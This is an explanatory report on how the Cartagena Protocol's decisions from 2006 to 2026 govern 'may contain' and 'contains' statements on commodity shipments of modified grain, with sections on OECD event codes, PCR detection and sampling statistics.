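| Element | Interim decision, 2004 | Swiss draft, 2005 (not adopted) | Curitiba decision, 2006 |
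|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo of unknown identity | "May contain": requested | "May contain", for organisms approved in the importing country: requested | "May contain": requested |
| Cargo of known identity | "Contains": encouraged | "Contains": requested | "Contains": requested |
| Names and event codes | Urged | Requested for all cargoes | Requested for all cargoes |
| Thresholds | Governments to send views | Countries may set their own | Not mentioned |
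| Separate document | A possibility for the final decision | One of several options | Need for one to be considered in 2010 |
| Trade with non-Parties | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt from the detailed statement |

The dispute over whose approvals should determine the list remained unresolved because the phrase "domestic regulatory frameworks" does not specify whether they are the exporter's or the importer's. Garton and colleagues conclude that exporters may be able to choose. *Analysis of the MOP 3 Article 18.2(a) decision* (Lim and Lim, 2006), written for the Third World Network, argues that the organisms need approval in both countries. On this reading, an event that is legal in the exporting country but prohibited in the importing country would fall outside the required list, although it is the one an importer most wants to know about. The importing country would have to use its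 own law to demand that information.

Neither reading covers experimental crops that accidentally enter trade. Shortly before the Montreal meeting, an American maize called Bt10 turned up in commercial exports. It was unapproved, so no list of authorised events would have included it. The European Union responded with an emergency rule requiring certificates showing that certain maize products were free of Bt10.

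The condition for using "contains" is also vague, because the decision doesn't define identity preservation. ICTSD expected the choice between the two phrases to rest largely with the exporter. Lim and Lim therefore advise importing countries to define the condition in their own laws, so that an exporter can't avoid the word indefinitely by never setting up an identity preservation system. Exporters have some reason not to want to know what is in a shipment, since a test can prove "contains" wrong.

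The Parties postponed the question of whether a stand-alone document was needed to their fifth meeting, and governments would report on their experience in time for it. Meanwhile, exporters could keep using invoices, though any country could require a stand-alone document under its own law. The rule on contact points offered another way to reach the biosafety authority, since a government could designate it as the contact. Lim and Lim point out that a contact inside the trade may know little about biosafety, and that exporter and importer are often branches of the same company, such as Cargill in Brazil and Cargill in South Africa.

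### Two cargoes and their statements

Suppose a Brazilian exporter has kept one variety of modified soya separate from farm to ship and is selling it to a buyer in another Party. The statement on the invoice could read:

> This shipment **contains** living modified organisms for direct use as food or feed, or for processing. They are not intended for intentional introduction into the environment.
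>
> Common name: soybean. Scientific name: *Glycine max*. Commercial name: Roundup Ready.
>
> Unique identifier: MON-Ø4Ø32-6.
>
> Further information: Biosafety Clearing-House (internet address); exporter (name and telephone number).

Now take a bulk cargo of maize from an imaginary Party whose farmers grow two authorised events as well as unmodified maize. Elevators have mixed all of it, so the exporter writes:

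> This shipment **may contain** one or more living modified organisms for direct use as food or feed, or for processing. They are not intended for intentional introduction into the environment.
>
> Common name: maize. Scientific name: *Zea mays*. Commercial names: YieldGard; Roundup Ready.
>
> Unique identifiers: MON-ØØ81Ø-6; MON-ØØ6Ø3-6.
>
> Further information: Biosafety Clearing-House (internet address); exporter (name and telephone number).

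Either statement gives a customs laboratory specific events to test for. If the laboratory finds no modified soya in the first cargo, the first statement is false. If it finds neither event in the maize, the second statement is still true, but finding a third maize event would show that the list was incomplete.

The maize exporter can list every event that farmers in the country grow. This is harmless if there are only two, but with twenty the importer would get a long list that doesn't show which events are likely to be in the hold. African delegates raised this problem in Curitiba, because each extra event can require another risk assessment and test.

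Paragraph 5 of the decision invites governments to tell the Clearing-House which events farmers grow in each planting cycle, and in which areas. An importer who knew where the grain came from could use these records to shorten the "may contain" list, if the exporting country had supplied them.

### If the exporter is outside the Protocol

If the same maize sails from New Orleans instead, paragraph 4 does not apply, because the United States is not a Party. Paragraph 4 therefore does not require the shipping papers to include either phrase, the names, the codes or the Clearing-House address. Article 24's general requirement that such shipments be consistent with the Protocol's objective still applies. The decision also urges non-Party governments to ensure that the papers give a contact point, but this is not binding. The exporter must provide the full maize statement only if the importing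 country's law or the buyer's contract requires it.

Many delegates considered the exemption superfluous, because a treaty cannot bind an exporting country that has not joined it. But paragraph 4 is also addressed to importing Parties. Without the exemption, the Parties would have been requesting each importing country to require the list for all its commodity imports, including those from the United States. Mayet (2006), writing for the African Centre for Biosafety, points out that national laws carrying out the decision would have extended the rule to non-Party exporters. The exemption removed the international request, so an importing government that wanted the list from American exporters had to defend the requirement as its own policy.

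Mayet goes further and argues that the exemption expressly permits trade agreements to waive an importing country's documentation law. The text does not support this. It exempts trade with non-Parties only from "the specific requirements set out in this paragraph", without mentioning national law, and the preamble recalls each Party's right to take more protective action. Her political worry is more persuasive, because a small importer in trade talks with the United States could no longer point to the decision to justify its demands.

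Lim and Lim read the exemption the opposite way. They argue that since it covers only paragraph 4, the rest of the decision should apply to trade with non-Parties. This is a fair reading, but it helps importers little, because paragraph 4 sets out all the useful contents of the shipping documents.

### Stray kernels

The decision does not mention unintended presence by name. The closest provision is paragraph 6, under which "may contain" does not require exporters to list modified organisms of "species other than those that constitute the shipment". If modified soya from a dirty conveyor ends up in a maize cargo, the exporter does not have to list the soya event.

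The harder case is stray material of the same species. Suppose an exporter ships conventional maize, and a few kernels of a modified variety get in. Lim and Lim argue that if the shipping documents use "may contain", the exporter must list the modified variety, because it is maize in a maize cargo. According to Mayet, the exporter need not list it, because accidental kernels do not "constitute" the shipment. ICTSD reported that the wording was vague enough for governments to interpret as they wished, though most non-governmental observers agreed with Lim and Lim. Garton and colleagues also describe Lim and Lim's reading as the dominant view.

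The grammar supports Lim and Lim's reading. "Those" refers back to "species", and the species that constitutes a maize shipment is maize, whether or not a given kernel is modified. The negotiating record also supports it. Someone in the contact group proposed a paragraph stating that the requirements do not apply to unintended presence, as New Zealand had wanted in 2005, but the final text omits it.

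But paragraph 6 only covers what an exporter may leave off a list, not whether a conventional cargo with a few stray kernels needs one. Paragraph 4 applies to papers "accompanying" modified organisms and sets no minimum amount. On a strict reading, one modified kernel would be enough for paragraph 4 to apply, which is the result New Zealand feared. The decision does not rule out a narrower reading, which would count only the organisms that the exporter meant to sell.

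So the case for listing is strong when a cargo already carries "may contain" and the stray event belongs to the same crop. For a cargo sold as conventional, listing depends on the importing country's law and its threshold. It also depends on them for a stray second event in the Brazilian soya, because that cargo's papers use "contains" and paragraph 6 explains only "may contain". Chetaille considers the reference to the importing country's requirements a compromise that suited both the European Union and New Zealand. It implicitly recognised European thresholds without mentioning any.

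### A date for considering "contains"

Brazil's first draft would have made "contains" the rule for every modified commodity cargo by 2010. Under the adopted text, the Parties would instead review their experience at the fifth meeting, in 2010, "with a view to considering a decision" at the sixth, in 2012. Lim and Lim note that an earlier version had "adopting" instead of "considering", but still conclude that "may contain" should no longer be an option after 2012. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin also inferred that the phrase would be allowed until that year.

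Both were too confident, because paragraph 4 has no expiry date and the Parties had promised only to consider a change. They worked by consensus, so a single exporter could block any change, as Brazil and New Zealand had just shown. Later meetings left "may contain" in place.

The review was also to examine what help developing countries had received. Paraguay could not truthfully write "contains" on its soya papers and list the right events unless somebody built and paid for a system to keep the varieties apart. Its competitors in Argentina and the United States would not be asked to do the same. Lim and Lim accepted that governments might need assistance but did not want public money to subsidise the international companies that run silos and ports.

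### Who welcomed the decision

Lim and Lim welcomed the decision as a minimum standard. They said it would encourage separation and traceability worldwide and "restore the burden to its rightful place", meaning on the exporter, and they urged importing countries to write it into national law quickly. According to EcoAméricas' *Big issues at MOP-3 and COP-8... but progress?*, Brazilian officials also claimed progress on labelling, but green groups dismissed the advances as insignificant.

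Mayet objected that the new rule really applied only to Brazilian exports, because Brazil was the only major exporter of modified crops that was also a Party. This overlooks Paraguay, but Brazil had about five times Paraguay's area of modified crops, and the United States, Canada and Argentina were all exempt. Mayet also predicted that the exemption would discourage exporters from joining the Protocol, since a country that ratified it would take on paperwork its competitors could avoid. The United States, Canada and Argentina are still outside the Protocol, although they had stayed out before 2006 as well. Uruguay, another member of the old Miami Group, joined later despite the exemption.

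Her criticism of the label itself rests partly on a 2004 workshop paper by Christine von Weizsäcker, which complained that "may contain" labels were flooding the feed trade. Von Weizsäcker wrote that exporters were putting the phrase even on cargoes that could have passed as free of modified organisms. The Curitiba decision made this a little harder for exporters in Party countries, who now had to list transformation events next to the phrase, but it did nothing about the practice elsewhere.

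Mayet also disputed the traders' claim that they could not keep varieties apart. She argued that the European Union, China, Japan and South Korea all required identification and tolerated no unapproved events, yet exporters managed to supply them. In two southern Brazilian states, more than 95 percent of grain elevators tested soya for Monsanto's trait so that the company could collect royalties. Such a test detects one known trait and does not identify every event in a mixed cargo, but the practice shows that elevators could test routinely when somebody had a financial reason to require it.

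## What happened to the promised review after 2006

The Curitiba decision scheduled a review of the new shipping papers for 2010 and a possible decision on "contains" for 2012. In 2010 the Parties postponed that decision to 2014. In 2014 they asked each other to keep applying the 2006 rule and set no new date for reconsidering "may contain".

### Postponement in Nagoya

Documentation for commodity shipments was a minor item when the Parties met in Nagoya, Japan, from 11 to 15 October 2010. The main business was a supplementary treaty on liability for damage from modified organisms, which negotiators had agreed on only that Monday morning, after six years of talks.

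The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Fifth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2010) shows how quickly the Parties agreed on shipping papers, a subject on which the Montreal meeting had failed to reach agreement five years earlier. On Tuesday, sixteen Parties or groups of Parties and one non-Party, Argentina, spoke about the papers in a working group, and the chair then wrote a draft. On Wednesday, only Bolivia, Brazil, the European Union and Mexico commented on the draft before the group passed it on with spoken amendments. The plenary adopted it on Friday as decision BS-V/8.

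The official report lists the speakers without their arguments, so it doesn't show who wanted the delay. Brazil and Mexico had resisted stricter documentation rules in earlier years, and both took part in the last round of comments. Brazil was still worried about cost. Its representative, speaking about the liability treaty that week, called Brazil the biggest exporter of commodities among the Parties and warned against "costly and burdensome barriers" to trade.

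The delegates' evidence was a paper summarising the information the Secretariat had received about identifying commodity shipments and building the capacity to do so. The decision, as published by the Convention on Biological Diversity, describes that experience only as "limited". It gives neither the number of countries applying paragraph 4, the provision that contains the two statements and the list of events, nor an example of a cargo whose papers had helped or misled an importer. The Parties nevertheless treated the limited experience as grounds for postponing a choice, and added the question of a stand-alone document to the agenda for 2014.

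"Limited experience" could mean that few governments had applied the rule, or that many had applied it but few had reported their experience. The first seems more likely for much of the trade. Paragraph 4 relies on the importing country's own requirements, so a country without a biosafety law had little to apply. Shipments from the United States, Canada and Argentina fell outside the paragraph. Waiting longer would not produce experience with those shipments, and it would help with the rest only if importing countries passed laws.

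The Parties tried to speed this up by urging each other to put their biosafety laws into effect faster and to post them in the Clearing-House. They also asked governments to report, at least six months before the 2014 meeting, what obstacles they had met and what help they needed. But the delay carried no penalty for exporters of mixed grain, who could keep writing "may contain" until the Parties agreed on something else.

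Two other passages in BS-V/8 went slightly beyond the 2006 decision. One encouraged Parties to develop or use domestic systems that keep imported grain from being planted. For example, a government could require mills near the port to grind it. This is a more direct way to stop a villager from sowing food grain than any wording on an invoice, but it leaves the work to the importing country.

The other passage urged governments outside the Protocol to make sure that existing shipping documents carry the information required by paragraph 4. The appeal looks like a small gain for importers, because in 2006 the Parties had exempted trade with non-Parties from that paragraph. But the same exemption weakened the appeal, since an American exporter could reply that paragraph 4 requires no information for its cargoes.

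### The 2012 meeting deals with other papers

Because of the postponement, the sixth meeting's decision on shipping papers, BS-VI/8, does not change the rules for commodity shipments. Its text, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Handling, transport, packaging and identification of living modified organisms (Article 18)*, mainly covers seed, laboratory material and technical standards.

The Parties also considered whether seed and laboratory shipments needed a stand-alone document. According to a working paper from the Convention on Biological Diversity, this question goes back to another 2006 decision, in which the Parties asked governments how well commercial invoices and other existing documents were working for these shipments. In 2012 the Parties asked each other to keep using invoices or whatever documents national systems already required. Seed has stricter rules than grain,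 so a special form for grain now looked unlikely.

At the 2012 meeting, the Parties told the Secretariat to add a question to the form for the third national reports, in which governments describe how they carry out the Protocol. The question was whether a country requires the identifying information in existing documents, in a stand-alone document or in both. The answers could inform the debate about grain by showing how many governments had found invoices inadequate and introduced a form of their own.

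The Parties also had to consider whether the Protocol needed its own technical standards for handling and identification or could rely on those of other bodies. In 2012 they asked the Secretariat to look further into gaps and inconsistencies that an earlier study had found in existing standards. They also encouraged governments to support the Secretariat's request for observer status in the World Trade Organization committee on food safety and animal and plant health. In 2014 they took note of the Secretariat's analysis and recommended existing guidance, but did not commission a new standard.

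### What the Parties settled in 2014

The seventh meeting adopted decision BS-VII/8. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Handling, transport, packaging and identification (Article 18)*, the Parties asked each other to keep applying the 2006 decision and putting the information into existing documents. They also decided not to reconsider the need for a stand-alone document unless a later meeting asked for it.

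Until 2014, each decision on the stand-alone document specified the meeting that would consider it next, so the subject returned to the agenda automatically. After that, a government that wanted such a document had to persuade the others to reopen the subject. Because the body works by consensus, this gives an advantage to those who prefer the existing papers.

Decision BS-VII/8 contains no such sentence about "contains". In 2010 the Parties had postponed the choice about the two phrases ("the decision-taking referred to in paragraph 7" of the Curitiba decision) until this meeting. BS-VII/8 does not mention paragraph 7. In it, the Parties ask governments to continue with "paragraph 4 or 6, as appropriate", and paragraph 6 exists only to explain the expression "may contain". The natural reading is that the Parties considered the matter and kept both phrases.

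A government that wanted to reopen the issue could argue that the Parties never took the decision they had twice scheduled. The argument has some procedural merit, but it would not help importers much, because any change would still need consensus.

### What national reports can show

The decisions of 2010 and 2014 give no figure for how many countries require these papers, but the Secretariat can calculate one. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* sets out indicators for a review that compares the fifth national reports, due on 28 February 2026, with the fourth. One indicator, based on two questions in each round of reports, is the percentage of Parties that have put in place documentation requirements for commodity shipments. Several other indicators also bear on shipping papers, though not all have an earlier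 figure for comparison.

| Share of Parties that... | Basis for comparison |
|---|---|
| Require documentation for commodity shipments | Fourth national reports |
| Require documentation for contained use | Fourth national reports |
| Require documentation for release into the environment | Fourth national reports |
| Have qualified staff to run their biosafety systems | Fourth national reports |
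| Have the technical infrastructure to detect and identify modified organisms | Fourth national reports |
| Have access to detection methods and use them | None |
| Have access to certified reference materials and use them | None |

Certified reference materials are samples of known content that a laboratory uses to check its tests. The fifth reports can show how many governments say they have these materials, but not whether that number has grown.

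Percentages like these cover only the Parties that reported. Suppose 100 of the 173 Parties send in a report and 60 of them require papers for commodity shipments. That is 60 percent of the reporting Parties but only 35 percent of all Parties, and the true share could be anywhere from 35 to 77 percent, depending on the 73 that did not report. If more Parties report in the next round, the percentage can change even if no Party changes its law.

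Governments raised a similar point in Nairobi in summer 2026 while discussing the first global review of the parent Convention's biodiversity targets. Egypt wanted future assessments to distinguish limited implementation from limited reporting and data, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026). China asked for clarification that gaps in data are not gaps in implementation.

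The indicator also gives every country equal weight, so Brazil counts the same as an island state that imports a few shiploads a year. A rise of ten percentage points could therefore cover most of the grain traded between Parties or almost none of it. A "yes" means only that a requirement exists, not that customs officers ask for the papers or that the events listed on them match the grain in the hold. Governments report on themselves, which gives them some reason to answer "yes", although a "no" is probably reliable.

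The planned figure for overall compliance is even less informative about grain. The Secretariat will calculate it from three other indicators: whether Parties have measures in place to carry out the Protocol, whether they have posted the mandatory information in the Clearing-House, and whether they submitted a complete national report on time. None of these measures how many shipments inspectors checked or how many statements they found to be false, so a country could do well on all three without an official ever reading a cargo's papers.

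### Why governments have been slow to apply the rule

The Parties' requests to each other suggest that the first obstacle was a lack of domestic law. In 2010, ten years after governments adopted the treaty, the Parties were still urging each other to get their biosafety laws working, and in 2012 they repeated the appeal for seed and laboratory material. The gap does more harm for grain, which is exempt from the consent procedure the treaty applies to seed. Without a domestic law, it may be nobody's job to ask for the papers.

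Staff and laboratories were the next difficulty. In 2010, 2012 and 2014, the Parties asked for support to help developing countries build the capacity to apply the identification rules. By 2022 there was some progress. In their fourth review of the Protocol, published by the Convention on Biological Diversity, the Parties noted that almost all of them had permanent biosafety staff, but they also urged each other to give their biosafety institutions the necessary resources. A permanent official in the capital can draft regulations and answer questionnaires, but checking a cargo requires a customs officer who recognises an event code and a laboratory that can test for the modification it identifies.

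The third obstacle, and the one importing countries can do least about, is that the main supplier may be outside the Protocol. In that case, even a government with a good law and a good laboratory has to enforce its requirement alone. Its strongest sanction is to turn the ship away, which is expensive if the country needs the grain. The government may reasonably decide to accept a vague invoice and spend its money on testing.

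### The rule after the 2024 and 2026 meetings

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *COP-MOP decisions on handling, transport, packaging and identification* lists twelve decisions on shipping papers. Each of the first seven Meetings of the Parties adopted at least one, and the last was BS-VII/8. The list includes none from the next four meetings, including the one in Cali, Colombia, in 2024.

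The Parties turned instead to detecting modified organisms by testing, the subject of a 2024 decision. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Overview of activities for Parties and observers in the 2025-2026 biennium* (2026) lists the work the Secretariat planned before the twelfth meeting, in Yerevan. The work includes a workshop in Ljubljana, Slovenia, in September 2025 on detection and the role of customs in enforcing the Protocol, followed by online discussions among laboratories. The plan has separate entries for compliance, national reports and risk assessment, but none for shipping documents for commodities. The change of emphasis makes sense for an importer, because a laboratory can test a cargo from any country, while better wording in a decision would not bind exporters outside the treaty.

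The documentation indicator also made it possible for the subject to reach the agenda through the general review of the Protocol. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that a preparatory body in Nairobi adopted a recommendation on that review in August 2026. On 23 October, a plenary in Yerevan adopted eight decisions under the Protocol, according to an International Institute for Sustainable Development count reported in EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026). Those decisions, and six others adopted that day under the two related agreements, dealt with compliance and reporting, biosafety, gender, public awareness and invasive species. The Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity listed risk assessment of modified organisms among the conference's scientific topics.

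Neither list of topics includes commodity papers. Delegates may have mentioned them while discussing compliance or the general review, but nothing in the preparations or the reported results points to a new rule. An exporter in a Party country can therefore still write "may contain" on the papers for mixed grain, as long as the exporter also lists the events there. An importing country that wants "contains" on every cargo has to require it under its own law.

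## How a modified crop is named and how a cargo is tested

Unique identifiers such as MON-ØØ81Ø-6 come from the only identifier system that the Clearing-House uses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, designed the system as a key to its own database of approved crops. The OECD (2006) set out the current rules in its guidance for transgenic plants, which carry inserted genes.

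### The nine characters

Dashes divide the code's nine characters into three parts. The first two or three characters identify the developer that applied for approval, the next five or six identify the event, and the last is a check digit. In MON-ØØ81Ø-6, MON is Monsanto and ØØ81Ø is its maize event MON810, padded with zeros. The slash through each zero distinguishes it from the letter O.

Developers write their own codes, and they should do so by the time they first apply for commercial approval. The government that grants the approval reports the code to the OECD, which sends it to the Clearing-House through its database. Since every developer has its own prefix, two companies can number their events independently without producing the same code. The prefix records the original applicant, which may since have been sold. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *LMO Unique Identifiers (UIDs)* (2021)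 gives separate prefixes for Calgene, DEKALB and NatureMark, and notes Monsanto beside all three.

This procedure works well for crops on their way to market. But a developer may never apply for approval of an experimental event, and then an exporter has no code to write down. Some old entries also don't fit the format, such as a tomato listed by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) with the code "1345-4".

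### Working out the check digit

Anyone can calculate the last digit from the other eight characters. Each letter counts as its place in the alphabet, from 1 for A to 26 for Z, and each numeral counts as itself. The values are added up, then the digits of the total, until a single digit remains. For Monsanto's maize:

- M, O and N give 13 + 15 + 14 = 42.
- Ø, Ø, 8, 1 and Ø give 0 + 0 + 8 + 1 + 0 = 9.
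- The total is 42 + 9 = 51, and 5 + 1 = **6**.

If a clerk types MON-ØØ82Ø-6 by mistake, the total is 52, which reduces to 7 instead of 6, so the database can reject the entry. Typing the letter O for one of the zeros in the correct code adds 15 to the total, which changes the expected check digit to 3.

Adding digits repeatedly amounts to finding the remainder after division by nine, so the check misses any error that leaves this remainder unchanged. It catches any single numeral mistyped as another, except when 0 and 9 are confused. But it misses every swap of two characters, because order does not affect a sum. For example, MON-ØØ18Ø-6 passes, although it is the wrong code. This is a weakness because people often swap neighbouring characters when they type. The old ten-digit book numbers avoid it by giving each position a different weight.

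The check digit doesn't protect against a false declaration, because an exporter could copy a valid code onto the wrong cargo and the arithmetic would still be right. The three real codes in the sample shipping statements for soya and maize above (MON-Ø4Ø32-6, MON-ØØ81Ø-6 and MON-ØØ6Ø3-6) all add up to 51 and end in 6, but the check would miss a copied code even if their last digits differed. Somebody has to test the grain to find out whether the code matches it.

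### Plants that combine several events

Breeders often cross modified plants to combine their traits, and the trade calls the offspring "stacked". Under the 2006 guidance, the name of a stacked plant is the codes of its modified parents joined by a multiplication sign, as in MON-15985-7 × MON-Ø1445-2. The names can get long. MAFF, Japan's agriculture ministry, lists a maize called MON-87427-7 × MON-948Ø4-4 × MON-89Ø34-3 × SYN-IR162-4 × MON-ØØ6Ø3-6, which combines four Monsanto events with one from Syngenta.

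On shipping papers, the semicolon in "MON-ØØ81Ø-6; MON-ØØ6Ø3-6" means that the cargo may hold two kinds of modified maize, while a multiplication sign between the same codes means one kind of maize with both events.

The first version of the guidance, from the OECD (2002), let developers name a crop that combines several modification events either by joining the existing codes or by inventing a new one. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 65/2004* (2004) called for a new code, and the version kept in British law still does. The OECD removed the choice from its guidance in 2006, but the Clearing-House page of 2021 still describes it. Joined codes serve an importer better because they show a laboratory which events to test for, whereas an official who meets an unfamiliar single code must first check a database to learn that it refers to a combination.

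### What happens in the laboratory

The usual test detects DNA. A technician grinds the grain, extracts its DNA and runs a polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies one chosen stretch of DNA many millions of times. Two short pieces of DNA, called primers, mark where the copying starts and ends. If the sample lacks the chosen stretch, nothing is copied. A full analysis takes three steps.

**Screening.** Developers have built many modified crops from the same few parts, such as the 35S promoter (a genetic switch from the cauliflower mosaic virus) and the *nos* terminator (a stop signal from a soil bacterium). Tests that use primers for these parts can detect many different events at once. A positive result does not show which event is present, and it can occasionally come from the virus or the bacterium itself.

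Next, the technician identifies the event by looking for the junction where the inserted DNA meets the plant's own. One primer matches the insert and the other matches the plant DNA beside it. Each insertion lands in a different place in the genome, so each event has its own junction.

The laboratory estimates the share of modified material using real-time PCR, which tracks how fast copies of DNA build up. The laboratory compares the junction sequence with a gene that all maize plants have, then uses samples of known content, run alongside the unknown one, to convert the comparison into a percentage.

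The last two steps depend heavily on the developer. A laboratory has to know the junction's sequence to design primers for it, and the developer knows that sequence first. The laboratory also needs certified reference material from the event, which suppliers sell under the event's code. Williams and West describe one such product in their report for the American Oil Chemists' Society, *Report of the certification process for MON 87411 Maize Certified Reference Materials* (2024). In Brazil, companies supply both the method and the material when they get a new crop approved, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Detection and identification of living modified organisms* (2024), a background note for the Protocol's scientific advisers.

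A laboratory can sometimes make its own substitute. The same note reports that Thailand's agriculture department used a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) to make a reference for MON71800, a modified wheat. This works only if somebody has already published the sequence to put in the ring.

Grain handlers often use a cheaper method, a paper strip that changes colour on contact with the protein an inserted gene produces. Strips take minutes and need little training, but temperature can affect their results. *Sampling Plan and Test Protocol*, by Emslie, Whaites and colleagues, describes a 2007 trial of one brand on InVigor, a modified canola whose seeds contain very little of the protein. In an air-conditioned room, the strip could only just detect one modified seed in 50. At 12°C, it missed between five and seven of 30 samples that each held a modified seed, depending on who read it, and in hot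 conditions it often gave positive results for ordinary canola. A laboratory test for the same protein detected one modified seed in 100 in all 59 attempts.

### How many kernels to test

Nobody can test a whole cargo, so the result depends on a sample. If a share *p* of the kernels is modified, a kernel drawn at random is unmodified with probability 1 − *p*. A sample of *n* kernels contains no modified ones with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

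1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a cargo with 0.1 percent modified kernels, a sample of 3,000 gives 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The American grain inspection agency GIPSA (2000) and Emslie and colleagues both turn the formula around to find the sample that a given level of confidence requires:

| Modified kernels in the cargo | Sample for a 95% chance of catching one | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
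| 0.05% | 5,990 | 9,209 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 |
| 0.9% | 332 | 510 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |

The formula does not include the size of the ship. If the grain is perfectly mixed, a sample of 2,995 maize kernels, which weighs 881 grams by GIPSA's figures, is as informative about 60,000 tons as about one truckload.

The number of kernels needed rises quickly if an importer wants to identify every event. Suppose that ten events share the 0.1 percent equally. The 3,000 kernels will probably include a modified one, but the laboratory would need about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance of detecting any particular event.

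The formula also assumes that one modified kernel in the sample always gives a positive result. In practice, a larger sample can dilute the kernel until the test misses it. In GIPSA's example, a kit works on at most 400 kernels, so the inspector should divide the sample into eight lots of 400, test each one, and accept the cargo only if all eight are negative. With the InVigor test, validated to detect one seed in 100, the same assurance takes 30 tests.

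Sensitive tests create the opposite problem for sellers. Many countries tolerate a small amount of unintended presence, and a test that reacts to a single modified kernel can fail a cargo that is well within the limit. For example, a buyer who wants to reject grain with 0.9 percent modified kernels might test 332 kernels and reject the cargo if any are modified. A cargo with only 0.1 percent modified kernels would then fail 28 percent of the time.

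Emslie and colleagues recommend testing several small samples and allowing a few to be positive. For example, a laboratory could test ten samples of 100 kernels and accept the cargo if no more than two samples are positive. If the grain is well mixed and the test makes no errors, this plan would accept about 94 percent of cargoes with 0.1 percent modified kernels and reject almost 99 percent of those with 0.9 percent.

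### Uneven mixing in the hold

Grain goes into a ship bin by bin, and each bin may hold maize from a different district. If the modified kernels lie together, a sample from one spot can miss them all.

A cargo with 0.1 percent modified kernels may have all of them in one tenth of the grain, where they make up 1 percent. An inspector who takes 3,000 kernels from a single random place then finds modified maize only if that place is in the modified tenth, so the chance of detection is about 10 percent, compared with 95 percent if the cargo were evenly mixed. If the inspector instead splits the 3,000 kernels into 750 from each of four evenly spaced points as the ship unloads, the chance rises to about 40 percent. With 300 from each of ten points, one portion always comes from the modified tenth, and the chance is back to 95 percent.

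Real cargoes do have such patches. Paoletti, Heissenberger, Mazzara and colleagues (2006), in *Kernel lot distribution assessment (KeLDA)*, followed 15 soya cargoes as they were unloaded in the European Union. They took 100 portions from each cargo at regular intervals and measured the modified share by real-time PCR. In every cargo, the modified soya was distributed more unevenly than chance could explain. Using the same data, Esbensen, Paoletti and Minkkinen (2012), in *Representative sampling of large kernel lots I*, count only 13 of the 15 cargoes as highly uneven. By either count, the simple formula is unreliable for most of these cargoes.

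In the companion paper, *Representative sampling of large kernel lots II*, Minkkinen, Esbensen and Paoletti (2012) found that sampling error could be up to a hundred times the error from the laboratory analysis. An inspector would need at least 42 portions to judge the most uneven kind of cargo against the European limit of 0.9 percent. A government with a fixed budget should therefore spend it on better sampling before buying a more precise instrument.

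American officials worry less about uneven mixing. USDA's *Sampling* describes a simulated cargo of ten layers, half with no modified kernels and half with 2 percent. With fewer than ten evenly spaced portions, the results varied much more than the formula for random mixing predicts, but with ten or more the formula worked fairly well. USDA reasons that large elevators blend grain every time they move it, so a cargo is unlikely to contain many small, different layers, and inspectors can usually treat a sample as random.

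The European study is better evidence on that last point, because it measured cargoes after all the blending was done. Claudia Paoletti, who worked on it, gives a plausible reason in *Cotton is cotton, don't worry about sampling* (2014): elevators and ports handle grain in a fixed order, and some of that order remains in the hold. She recommends taking evenly spaced portions but doesn't give a number of portions that suits every cargo, because there is too little data on real cargoes.

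The disagreement matters less at an American export elevator than at the port of arrival. An automatic sampler that cuts the stream every 25 seconds takes more than 5,000 portions from a ship that loads in a day and a half, so it is very unlikely to miss a large patch. An official who climbs onto the cargo with a hand probe may take only a few portions, all from near the top.

### Crops that a laboratory can miss

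Careful sampling does not help if the laboratory has no suitable test, as can happen with unapproved events. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's background note, many laboratories in developing countries can screen for only a few common sequences, so they may miss a new crop made with different ones. If screening is positive but the tests for all known events are negative, the laboratory has detected something it cannot identify.

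German laboratories have responded by adding new sequences to their screening and by designing tests for crops approved only outside the European Union. They also use next-generation sequencing, which reads large amounts of DNA without a target chosen in advance. Brazil's laboratories choose their tests case by case, based on the species and the grain's origin. Both approaches need skilled staff, and Brazil's also depends on knowing where the cargo came from.

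#### Combined events

Stacked plants raise a different problem, because grinding destroys the evidence of which events were in the same kernel. If one sample of 1,000 kernels has ten that each carry events A and B, and another sample of 1,000 has ten with A alone and ten with B alone, the laboratory reports about 1 percent A and 1 percent B for both, even though the second has twice as many modified kernels. If a country has approved A and B separately but not in combination, only the first sample is illegal there.

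Testing kernels one at a time would show which events each one contains, but it would cost much more. Even then, a kernel with only event A might come from a single-event variety or from a stacked hybrid. Plants reshuffle their genes when they reproduce, so grain harvested from a stacked hybrid can include kernels with only some of its events.

#### Gene-edited plants

A breeder can use gene editing to change or delete a few letters of a plant's DNA without leaving any foreign sequence behind. Such a plant has no 35S promoter for a screening test to find and no junction to identify it by.

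A laboratory can still detect an edit if it knows exactly where to look. According to the Convention's note, research groups have designed PCR and sequencing tests for changes of a single DNA letter, and Belgian laboratories have joined working groups on the subject. Establishing the origin of a change is harder, because the same one-letter change can arise through natural mutation or older breeding methods. A positive test may therefore show that the change is present without showing that anyone made it in a laboratory. Other features of the plant's DNA may link it to a known variety, but proof that somebody edited it would usually have to come from the developer's records, so papers and a documented supply chain can provide information that the grain itself does not.

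#### Cost and the 2024 decision

Newer instruments solve some of these problems. Digital PCR divides a sample into thousands of tiny reactions and counts how many contain the target, so it needs no calibration curve. One version compares the event with a gene the plant naturally has, and so could measure new events without conventional reference material. In an online discussion in November 2023, experts in the Protocol's laboratory network considered digital PCR reliable but worried about the price of supplies and the small number of samples it can process. They valued sequencing for identifying unknown crops, but found it expensive and poor at measuring how much of a crop is present.

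The Parties took up these problems in Cali on 30 October 2024, in decision CP-11/8. The text, also titled *Detection and identification of living modified organisms* (2024) and published by the Convention on Biological Diversity, recognises "with concern" the high cost of laboratories and supplies for the new techniques, and adds that some developing countries cannot get the chemical reagents they need. The Parties urged each other to fund laboratories and invited governments, laboratories and developers to submit technical documents on the newer methods. They also encouraged countries to form regional networks. Such networks had already cut costs in several places, though some stopped working after their launch.

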